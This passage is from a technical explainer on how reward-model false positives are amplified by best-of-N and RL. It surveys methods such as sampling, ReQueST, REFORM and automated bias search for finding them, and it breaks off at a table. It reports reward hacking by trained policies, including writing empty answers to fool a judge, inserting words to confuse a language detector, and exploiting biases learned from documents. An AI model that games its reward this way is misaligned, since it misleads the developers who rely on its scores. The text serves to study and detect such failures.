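A reward model that wrongly scores one response in a thousand looks excellent on a test set, where each error counts once. Optimisation gives much more weight to some errors than to others, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high scores, including false positives. How much damage a false positive does depends on how strongly developers optimise and on whether the policy ever produces it.

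### The ceiling on best-of-N

Suppose a scorer can only pass or fail an answer. A share p of the policy's answers are right. The scorer wrongly passes a share a of the wrong answers and wrongly fails a share b of the right ones. We draw N answers and return one of those that pass, chosen at random. Each draw has these chances of passing:

- right and passed: p(1 − b)
- wrong and passed: (1 − p)a

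Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is therefore

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

This fraction does not depend on N. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't change the mixture of right and wrong answers among those that pass. If none passes, we have to return a failed answer, which is less likely to be right than one that passed whenever the scorer passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The fraction is therefore a ceiling on accuracy for every N. With b = 0, it reduces to the limit from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*.

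Suppose the scorer passes 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.1). If the policy is right 20% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. Ten draws give 75%, and twenty give 81%. If the policy is right only 2% of the time, the ceiling is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. The scorer is the same in both cases, but on the harder problems wrong answers are so common that most of the answers it passes are wrong.

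At the ceiling, the odds of a right answer are the starting odds multiplied by a factor of (1 − b) / a, which is 18 here. Removing every false negative would raise that factor only to 20 and the ceiling on the harder problems from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the factor to 180 and the same ceiling to 79%.

With a = 0 and b below 1, the ceiling is 100%, so false negatives only increase the number of draws needed. Suppose the policy is right 2% of the time and the scorer rejects 90% of its right answers. We would need about 1,500 draws for a 95% chance of returning a right answer, compared with about 150 if the scorer made no errors.

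Acceptance by a real scorer can raise the odds of correctness only slightly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that Qwen-PRM-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95% of correct reasoning steps and 69% of incorrect ones on the PRMBench benchmark. At those rates, acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by only about 1.4. The rates are for individual steps, not whole answers.

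With a graded score, best-of-N returns the top answer, so increasing N has much the same effect as raising the pass mark. Accuracy then depends on the mixture of right and wrong answers at the very top of the scale. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the reachable accuracy depends on the scorer's behaviour where its false-positive rate is close to zero, and that measurements at small N can't predict it. If the highest-scoring answers are false positives, accuracy eventually falls towards zero as N grows, but if those answers are very rare, this takes a very large N. For example, if they make up one in a million samples, best-of-N with N = 100 would encounter one on only about one prompt in 10,000.

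### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. To prove this, write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all responses y. Write the multiplied and rescaled policy as

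π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose a spurious reward region has a starting probability of one in a million. Every response in the region scores 14β higher than the responses outside it, which all have the same score. Optimisation multiplies the odds of landing in the region by e^14, or about 1.2 million. The odds become roughly 1.2 to 1, so the region ends with about 55% of the probability.

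| Starting probability of the region | Excess reward 7β | Excess reward 14β | Excess reward 21β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 52% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 57% |

Making the region a thousand times rarer raises the excess reward it needs by only about 7β. If β is 0.1, the 14β in the one-in-a-million example is 1.4 points, a gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. In that example, moving probability into the region raises the policy's mean reward by 7.6β and its KL penalty by 6.9β, so the move still improves the objective.

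### What a low average error guarantees

If the region in that example deserves no more reward than other responses, the reward model overrates it by 1.4 points. The error averages 0.0000014 points over the starting policy's responses. No ordinary test set would detect it, yet more than half of the optimal policy's responses fall in that region.

Experiments had shown the general pattern before this theory existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As policies were optimised against a smaller model, the large model's score rose and then fell. The paper's curves plot average scores, so they show how much true reward a policy loses but not which false positives it found.

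*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) works out when a low average error rules out such a loss. A reward model's error is the average gap between its reward and the true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The average is over the data distribution D, which gives the probability of each situation-action pair. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is *safe* for an error level ε and a regret limit L if, whenever a reward model has error at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L.

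The positive result is that if D gives some probability to every pair, it is safe for a small enough ε. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L

Here R is the true reward, J is the total true reward a policy earns, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. J can vary at most 1/(1 − γ) times as widely as R, so the right-hand side is never larger than L/√2 times the smallest probability in D. If the rarest pair has probability one in a million and we want regret below 0.5, the average error has to be below 0.00000035 of the reward range. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof would not help much.

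In practice, developers stop training the reward model at some achievable error ε. A data distribution D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the actions it takes have a total probability below ε under D. The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on those actions, where it gives the maximum reward. Its average error stays below ε because D so rarely covers those actions, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model.

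Changing the data distribution D does not always solve this. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever do the same thing. Any choice of D then gives at least one of them a probability of ε or less, so no distribution is safe. For an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri argues that this is realistic for chatbots, because a harmful request can be answered in many unusual styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could overrate one of these styles with hardly any increase in its average error.

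Regularisation, the general term for penalties such as the KL term, changes the guarantee. If D covers everything and ε is small enough, the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalised true reward. But D is still unsafe if it gives the actions of a worst-possible policy a probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite constant that depends partly on the regularisation. For RLHF with a KL penalty, data drawn from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one response that is both bad enough and improbable enough. Fluri expects language models to meet this condition because they give most possible responses a tiny probability.

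These results describe the worst case. D counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error limit, including one that training would almost never produce. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how far these failures explain the errors seen in practice. The theorems show that a disastrous policy is possible despite a low average error, but not how often one will result.

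### False positives and false negatives at equal noise

Best-of-N makes false positives much more costly than false negatives, but reinforcement learning also changes the policy. With random errors, this can remove the ceiling. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If w is the share of wrong responses, their equation for its rate of change is

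dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)², with J = 1 − a − b

Here J measures the scorer's accuracy, not the total reward as above, η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above 0, wrong responses eventually disappear, and errors affect only how long this takes. If J is below 0, wrong responses come to dominate. Best-of-N always samples from the same policy, whereas training raises the share of right answers and then samples from the updated policy. The prediction assumes random errors and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, the policy settles at a mixture that depends on J.

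False positives still reduce performance more than false negatives do over a limited training run. Gupta and Joshi compare two of these experiments on Python programming, both with J = 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

The equation may explain this. Suppose 90% of responses are wrong. With a false positive rate a of 0.1 and a false negative rate b of 0.6, the scorer passes 13% of responses and σ is 0.34. With the two rates exchanged, it passes 63% and σ is 0.48. J is 0.3 in both cases, but the policy learns about 1.4 times as fast with mostly false negatives, because GRPO divides by σ, which is smaller when passes are rare. When 90% of responses are right, the policy learns faster with mostly false positives. So for random errors, the advantage of false negatives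 over false positives should be largest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used GRPO to retrain a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random errors added to its rewards. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with a false-negative rate of 10%, and 46.8% with a false-positive rate of 10%. With a second training method, the same errors lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.8 points respectively. These differences are small, and if most of the training responses were wrong, the false-positive setting corrupted more rewards even though the error rates were equal.

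Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* by keeping the total amount of noise constant. They studied self-rewarding training, in which the policy supplies its own rewards, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. This can go badly wrong when the policy is confident. Suppose five of eight answers share the same mistake, two are right, and one has a different mistake. The majority rule rewards the five and rejects the two right answers, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong.

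To separate the effects of over-reward and under-reward, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, adding errors to the true rewards in controlled proportions. Final performance rose as they shifted the errors from over-reward towards under-reward. Under-reward weakened the push towards right answers, whereas over-reward also pushed the policy towards wrong ones. In real self-rewarding runs, the errors drifted towards over-reward as training went on.

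The difference between false positives and false negatives is much larger when the errors are systematic. One verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 100%. Both policies learned more slowly but still recovered. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. False negatives can stop progress if they cover a whole subject, since the policy then has no way to earn reward in that subject.

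Another verifier passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving because almost everything it wrote earned full reward. The experimenters then halved the range of accepted errors by passing only wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but produced worse policies, especially for OLMo, apparently because training pushed the answers steadily in one direction.

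### Errors that do little harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that reward errors can be harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on how they affect the growth of true reward during training. Their theory uses a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

Errors are usually benign if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average, in line with the rule for partial reward. Errors on very improbable responses are also benign for a limited training time T. If the affected responses start with a total probability of at most

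2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

then the policy trained on the mistaken rewards stays within a distance ε of the policy trained on the true ones. Here ε is the permitted difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error, and B limits the size of the numbers that represent each response.

This bound is consistent with the one-in-a-million example because the KL formula describes the best possible policy, while the bound describes how far training gets in a given time. Gradient training changes a response's probability slowly when that probability is small. In the simplest case, a response with a reward advantage of 1 takes roughly 1/(starting probability) units of training time to become common, which is about 10 units if it starts at 10% and about a million if it starts at one in a million. The starting probability that the bound permits shrinks exponentially with T, so the guarantee weakens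 quickly as training continues.

The beneficial errors are those that give too little reward to a mediocre response. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The mediocre response was more common at the start, so the policy concentrated on it and stalled. When Shang and colleagues changed the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best response.

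This argument supports tolerating some false negatives, but not false positives. The same mechanism makes mild false positives more harmful. A bad response with a middling reward can slow training if it is more common than the best response, even though the best response scores higher.

They found a similar effect in a language model. Qwen3-1.7B's answers had to satisfy two constraints. When the model earned half the reward for each constraint and one was much easier at the start, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. Other pairs of constraints gave the opposite result, so partial credit is not always worse.

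Shang and colleagues also tested whether their classification helps choose a reward model. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Ignoring ranking errors that the theory treats as harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained policy's quality, but the correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so those responses do not seem to be the main reason accuracy predicts training results poorly.

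### Whether the policy can reach the error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a systematic false positive does the most damage when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one study they review, for instance, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward without reducing accuracy on new problems.

This fits the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which tested many three-token trigger phrases. Common phrases that appeared with worse answers caused collapse, and those that appeared with better answers caused a plateau. Rarer phrases also spread if they appeared with better answers, but those that appeared with worse answers faded away, even though the verifier always rewarded them. The policy was presumably earning more of its reward from correct answers without the phrase.

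"Rarer" is relative here, since all the candidate phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers. Even a fairly common false positive can therefore fail to become established during optimisation, and one that appeared in only one in a million answers would have far fewer chances.

The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found shows how far the KL optimum can be from anything that training reaches. Strings from one version of their search outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points on average. If a policy's ordinary answers scored as well as GPT-5's, and β were 0.1, that margin would be 263 times β. The KL optimum would then give half of the probability to such strings even if their starting probability were 1 in 10^114, which is far too low for any training run to sample one by chance.

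A policy can reach a false positive more easily when milder versions of it also receive extra reward. For example, a policy can become slightly more verbose, receive more reward, and continue in that direction without needing to sample a very long answer at the start. It gets no such intermediate reward for gibberish that scores highly only when nearly complete. A risk estimate based only on how likely the initial policy is to produce each false positive misses this difference.

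Whether a policy finds a false positive also depends partly on chance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judge that graded outputs pass or fail could be made to accept empty ones. Five of ten training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to write nothing, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. One clean training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no reachable false positives. The evidence on which false positives a policy can reach is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

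Behaviour a policy learned before reinforcement learning can matter more than behaviour it finds by chance. In another study in the survey, researchers first trained six models on reasoning examples, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true reward levelled off.

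A policy may not even need examples of a behaviour to learn that a reward model favours it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents that described 52 biases of reward models, including invented ones such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about. A policy that has read about a bias may not have to discover it by trial and error, so the frequency of the favoured behaviour before training can greatly understate the risk.

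## Finding false positives by sampling and by search

The simplest way to look for false positives is to sample responses from the policy, score them, and get an independent judgement of the highest-scoring ones. This finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. Searching directly for high scores can find much rarer errors, but it can also turn up behaviours that no policy would produce.

### What a clean sample rules out

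Suppose false positives make up a share p of the policy's responses. The chance that n independent draws contain none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If we draw 3,000 responses and find no false positives, we can say with 95% confidence that false positives make up at most about 0.1% of responses. But if responses from a region with spuriously high reward have a probability of one in a million, we would miss them in 3,000 draws 99.7% of the time. We would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Optimisation can then make these rare responses common.

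*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) studied catastrophic failures of trained agents and measured the expected number of episodes needed to find one. With random testing this number is 1/p, where p is the probability of failure in each episode, so a one-in-a-million failure takes a million episodes on average. To find failures sooner, the paper used records from the agent's training.

Judging a response usually takes much more work than scoring it, so it makes sense to score many responses and judge few. Suppose we score 100,000 responses and judge only the 500 that outscore a trusted answer to the same prompt. If all 500 are good, false positives under the reference definition make up at most about 3 in 100,000 of the policy's responses. The bound depends on the number of responses we scored, because any such false positive among the 100,000 would have been among the 500 we judged.

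The bound assumes that the judge recognises every false positive. If the judge notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. It also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't hold for a sample of a thousand responses to each of a hundred prompts, which would probably miss an error that occurs on only one prompt in a thousand. The bound applies only to the policy that produced the responses, and training then changes that policy.

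*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy's responses to prompts with images before and after reinforcement learning, and keeps the cases where the training reward is higher for the later response. Qwen3-VL-235B, which was not used in training, then labels those responses for reward hacking, using the image and a reference response. The resulting rate estimates how often the higher-scored responses involve hacking.

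### ReQueST and imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues built an early system that searches for a reward model's errors before any agent acts on them. They called it ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts with a generative model, trained on recordings of random behaviour, which estimates the probability p(τ) of a sequence of states and actions τ. The program then invents sequences that maximise

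J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

A user labels each step of an invented sequence as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model retrains on the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. J measures how useful a sequence would be to label, and the team used four versions of it:

- uncertainty, measured by disagreement among several reward models trained from different random seeds
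- predicted reward, added up over the sequence
- the negative of predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model considers unsafe
- novelty, the average distance from sequences that the user has already labelled

A program that maximises predicted reward also searches for false positives, because it tends to produce behaviour that the reward model overrates. The user can then correct the score.

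The weight λ controls realism. At λ = 0 the program can generate impossible sequences, while a large λ keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. For the reward-maximising query, λ works much like the coefficient β of a KL penalty. Under that penalty, the optimal policy's most probable behaviour maximises r(τ) + β log π₀(τ), where π₀ is the starting policy. If the generative model matched the starting policy and λ equalled β, the query would show the user this behaviour. It could still miss a spurious region made up of many behaviours that are individually unlikely but together hold most of the probability.

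The clearest results come from a navigation task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal and has to avoid a trap. The agent started in a corner far from the trap during training, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. The reward model began with a few demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right to reach the goal. It extrapolated that going further in that direction was good, so the first reward-maximising queries were in the top right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the queries clustered inside the goal.

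The final reward model recognised 100% of unsafe states and rarely classified a neutral or unsafe state as good. Its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines used labels only for behaviour from the training environment. They recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The team designed this task as a sanity check for ReQueST. With λ = 0, a query could place the agent anywhere in the square. The simulated user applied the true reward without error. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

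The navigation results also don't show that the reward-maximising query was necessary. Removing it while keeping the other three did no harm, whereas removing the uncertainty query did. The novelty queries tended to land in the corners of the square, so they probably exposed the same error. Even choosing positions uniformly at random worked, though it took more labels. A two-dimensional square is small enough to cover in several ways, unlike the space of possible texts.

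The best λ depended on the task. In a car-racing game, where the reward model worked from images, the program did best when it generated only sequences that its model of the game predicted to be possible. The team suggests that unrealistic images are hard to label and that they weren't needed here because the game didn't change between training and testing.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to eat apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the generative model. One contractor spent eight hours drawing reward curves for 500 clips of random behaviour. Drawing them for 200 clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest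 predicted reward took another two hours.

In the version with an edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't measure how much the reward-maximising clips contributed. About 94% of the human time went into making imagined behaviour realistic enough to judge, and about 1% went into judging the optimised clips.

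Rahtz and colleagues anticipated one problem without any search. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best-scoring behaviour would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The team therefore added a bonus for eating the apple.

### Scoring every one-token answer

If there are few enough possible responses, we can score them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for answers one token long in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model handles as a single unit. They took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all high on the RewardBench leaderboard for their size. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer and ranked the tokens by score. This took about 256,000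 scores for each model built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for each built on Meta's Llama 3.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) near the top. The other put "freedom" first. Neither ranking is clearly wrong, because the question has no correct answer.

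For an outside reference, Christian and colleagues used about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The reward models scored the same topics as answers to a similar question. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between reward models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models.

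One reward model ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models placed it substantially higher. These look like false positives by ranking. The human ranking is only a rough reference, because it comes from a website's users, who are not a representative sample and who saw pictures and other context that the reward models did not.

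Some errors can be found without a human ranking. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, most tokens that had scored well now scored badly, as they should. A few scored well on both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". "Depends" is a defensible answer to either question, but "sonder" can hardly be both the best and the worst thing, so at least one of its high scores is probably a false positive.

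Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This might be because common words are more positive on average, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. The association remained significant in two of the ten reward models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Word frequency is therefore a plausible spurious feature, though a regression cannot prove that it causes the higher scores.

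Christian and colleagues suspected that the frequency effect comes from the language models on which the reward models were built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports the idea that reward models inherit preferences from these language models. The researchers used ten reward models to score one-token answers to 54 prompts. On average, the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included five words about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. These differences are not errors in themselves, since "love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, but they show that a high score can reflect something other than the judges' preferences.

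Scoring every one-token answer leaves no sampling error, but it reveals little about longer responses. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, so the 2025 study used a gradient-guided search for those and for longer ones. On the "greatest thing" prompt, the best single token for one reward model, "LOVE", had scored 4.6. The search found a three-token answer, `**LIFE.`, that scored 9.4. The best one-token score can therefore be far below that of a slightly longer answer. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how the biases they found would interact with a pretrained policy and a KL penalty.

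### REFORM and readable failures

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for longer responses that people could still read. Their method, REFORM, counts a response as a valid failure only if it clearly belongs to a known class, preferred or non-preferred, and the reward model gives it a score that contradicts that class. A non-preferred response counts as a failure if it outscores the preferred response to the same prompt, which is the ranking definition of a false positive.

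To generate false positives, they use a policy trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write responses that people would reject. At each step this policy, written π⁻, proposes its five most probable next tokens. The program picks the one that maximises

r(x, text so far + token) + α log π⁻(token | x, text so far)

Here x is the prompt and α sets how much fluency counts. This is much like ReQueST's objective applied one token at a time. The method scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, so those scores are only approximate. To look for false negatives, the program uses an ordinary aligned policy and searches for responses with low reward.

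Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on 512 examples from each of two public preference datasets, hh-rlhf and BeaverTails. They compared it with random changes to the text and with prompting a large language model to vary named attributes. REFORM was better than both at finding false negatives. It only roughly matched them at finding false positives, so using the reward model to guide the search gave no clear advantage. Letting the policy propose ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more false positives but made the text less readable.

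Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the responses belonged to the intended class by rating how harmful they were, but people's preferences depend on more than harm. One of the paper's false negatives involves a question about what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave a garbled refusal a score of −3.6 and a suggestion to use dirt or cat litter a score of 0.7. A judge who considers only harm would prefer the refusal, but someone who wanted a harmless prank might prefer the suggestion.

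The two researchers then added failures to the training data. They chose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model ordered most confidently, and generated variants of both responses in each pair. They kept a variant if it reversed the order of the scores, and assumed that it had the intended class without asking people to check. The hh-rlhf training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, or two new pairs for each one selected. If they generated one variant per response, nearly every variant must have reversed the order, which would be surprising because the method found only some of the false positives on the test data.

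They retrained the reward models from scratch on the enlarged datasets and tested them with longer text, odd capitals, repetition and misspellings. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than before, though the models became slightly less resistant to odd capitals. According to the paper's formula, the test altered only the preferred response in each pair, so it measures resistance to false negatives and gives no direct evidence that false positives became less common.

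Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on hh-rlhf and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, these are net changes of about three and nine pairs, too few to show a real loss. Policies optimised against the retrained BeaverTails model performed about as well as before or slightly better. But the failures were useful only when mixed with the original data. When the researchers fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy fell to 51.51%, close to guessing, and a penalty meant to keep its internal representations stable raised this only to 52.32%.

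### High-scoring gibberish and random sampling

The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found shows how badly random sampling can do as a test for strange inputs. They ran both versions of their search on the Llama-based reward model discussed earlier and on one built on Qwen. The table gives the percentage of sequences that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| What the reward model scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
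|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Optimised sequences, version 1 | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimised sequences, version 2 | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. None of the 800 random sequences outscored the GPT-5 answer on this model, so by the 3/n rule at most about 0.4% of such sequences would. Optimisation nevertheless found false positives that scored far above the GPT-5 answer. There are so many possible sequences that even a tiny fraction of them can include a vast number of false positives, so finding none in a random sample doesn't show that the model reliably rejects nonsense.

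Random sampling did a little better on the Qwen-based model, where 1% of random sequences scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. The low average score on random inputs still didn't indicate how high a score optimisation could reach, because the average reflects typical nonsense, while a search looks for the nonsense that scores highest.

A sample drawn from an ordinary policy can still correctly indicate that the policy almost never writes such strings.

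### Cost, access, realism and judgement

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Realism of the finds | Who judged the finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and judging the highest scores | Very many draws for rare errors | Policy outputs and scores | High, since the policy wrote them | An independent person or model |
| ReQueST | A generative model and step-by-step labels | A simulator or recordings, and usually gradients | Adjustable through λ | Simulated users for Reddy and colleagues, contractors for Rahtz and colleagues |
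| Scoring every token | Up to 256,000 scores per prompt | Scores and the vocabulary | Low for most prompts | The researchers, with human rankings for comparison |
| REFORM | Five partial responses to score for each token written | Scores and a policy's token probabilities | Fairly readable text | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 |
| Search by Zhang and colleagues | A full optimisation run | Scores only | None, since the text is gibberish | Comparison with GPT-5 answers |

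Methods that need only scores can test a reward model whose weights are private. At five scores per token, REFORM needs about 1,000 scores to write a 200-token response. That is far fewer than the three million random draws needed to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-a-million region, if the search leads there. A failed search gives no bound like 3/n, because a search does not draw responses at random. It may have stopped at a local maximum or never tried the right kind of response, and another search might succeed.

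The reward model under test cannot be used to check the outputs that a search finds, because it has already given them high scores. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this problem in Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project that searched for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The first version maximised a reward model's estimate of the probability that a response was unsafe. It found prompts that produced unsafe responses, but it also found prompts that produced responses the reward model wrongly scored as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared responses, which proved harder to exploit.

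Other reward models can do part of the judging. Zhang and colleagues' Adv-RM method searches for readable responses that one reward model scores highly while others disagree. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and the method misses any error that all the models share.

More realistic false positives are harder to verify. A person can quickly confirm that gibberish is a bad answer, but a fluent answer with a subtle mistake takes longer to check and may fool the person as well as the reward model. A policy is also more likely to produce these convincing errors, so the false positives that are easiest to verify tend to be the least relevant to ordinary training.

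Search and sampling work better together than separately. Suppose a search turns up several overrated answers that contain the same phrase. A program can look for that phrase in a million ordinary responses from the policy, and a person needs to judge only the responses that contain it, since judging all million would be far too expensive. The result is an estimate of how often the policy produces this kind of false positive. This requires knowing which feature the overrated answers share, and Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their method finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them.

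## Naming a bias and writing a regression test for it

After a search returns a batch of overrated answers, someone still has to read them and propose a reason, such as "this reward model gives higher scores to text with extra spaces". Developers can check such a claim on responses the search didn't produce. If it holds, they can turn it into a test to run each time they retrain the reward model.

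### Proposing a bias and checking it

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models for both the guessing and the checking. They describe each suspected bias as an attribute A in plain English, and measure two numbers for it:

- R(A), the average change in the reward model's score when a response gains the attribute
- J(A), how often an independent judge prefers the version with the attribute

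If R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 50%, the reward model gives a higher score for something the judge marks as a flaw. The judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, used here in place of the true reward.

The team wrote 20 topics by hand, such as debugging Python code or asking for an AI's opinion of a politician, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The search then ran separately for each topic:

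1. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores.
2. A second language model, the rewriter, adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. Each answer and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair.
3. The reward model scores both versions, which gives R(A). The program drops the weakest candidates, and the judge compares the pairs for the rest, which gives J(A).
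4. The program keeps the candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A). A language model writes four variations of each, and the search returns to step 2.

The prompt in step 1 does not mention reward models, because if it did, the language model might list biases it had read about in training. The program also reverses the scores, so the prompt presents the highest-scoring answers as the worst. This steers the proposals towards attributes that a reader might dislike.

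The loop in steps 2 to 4 can reach attributes that appear in none of the original answers. In the topic about political opinions, one sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed typographical errors as an attribute. Adding typos lowered the score by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led the search to triple spaces. The judge chose the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

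Wang and colleagues compared this loop with a single batch of the same number of proposals, 320 per topic. Six of the 20 topics produced attributes that passed the filters. On those six, the loop generally found stronger and more varied biases than the single batch, but the team ran each version only once.

After the search, they tested the surviving candidates on new prompts with three rewriters. They then removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. The final test used prompts that the search had never used, and an effect had to be statistically significant for at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

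### Ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B

This experiment used Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters.

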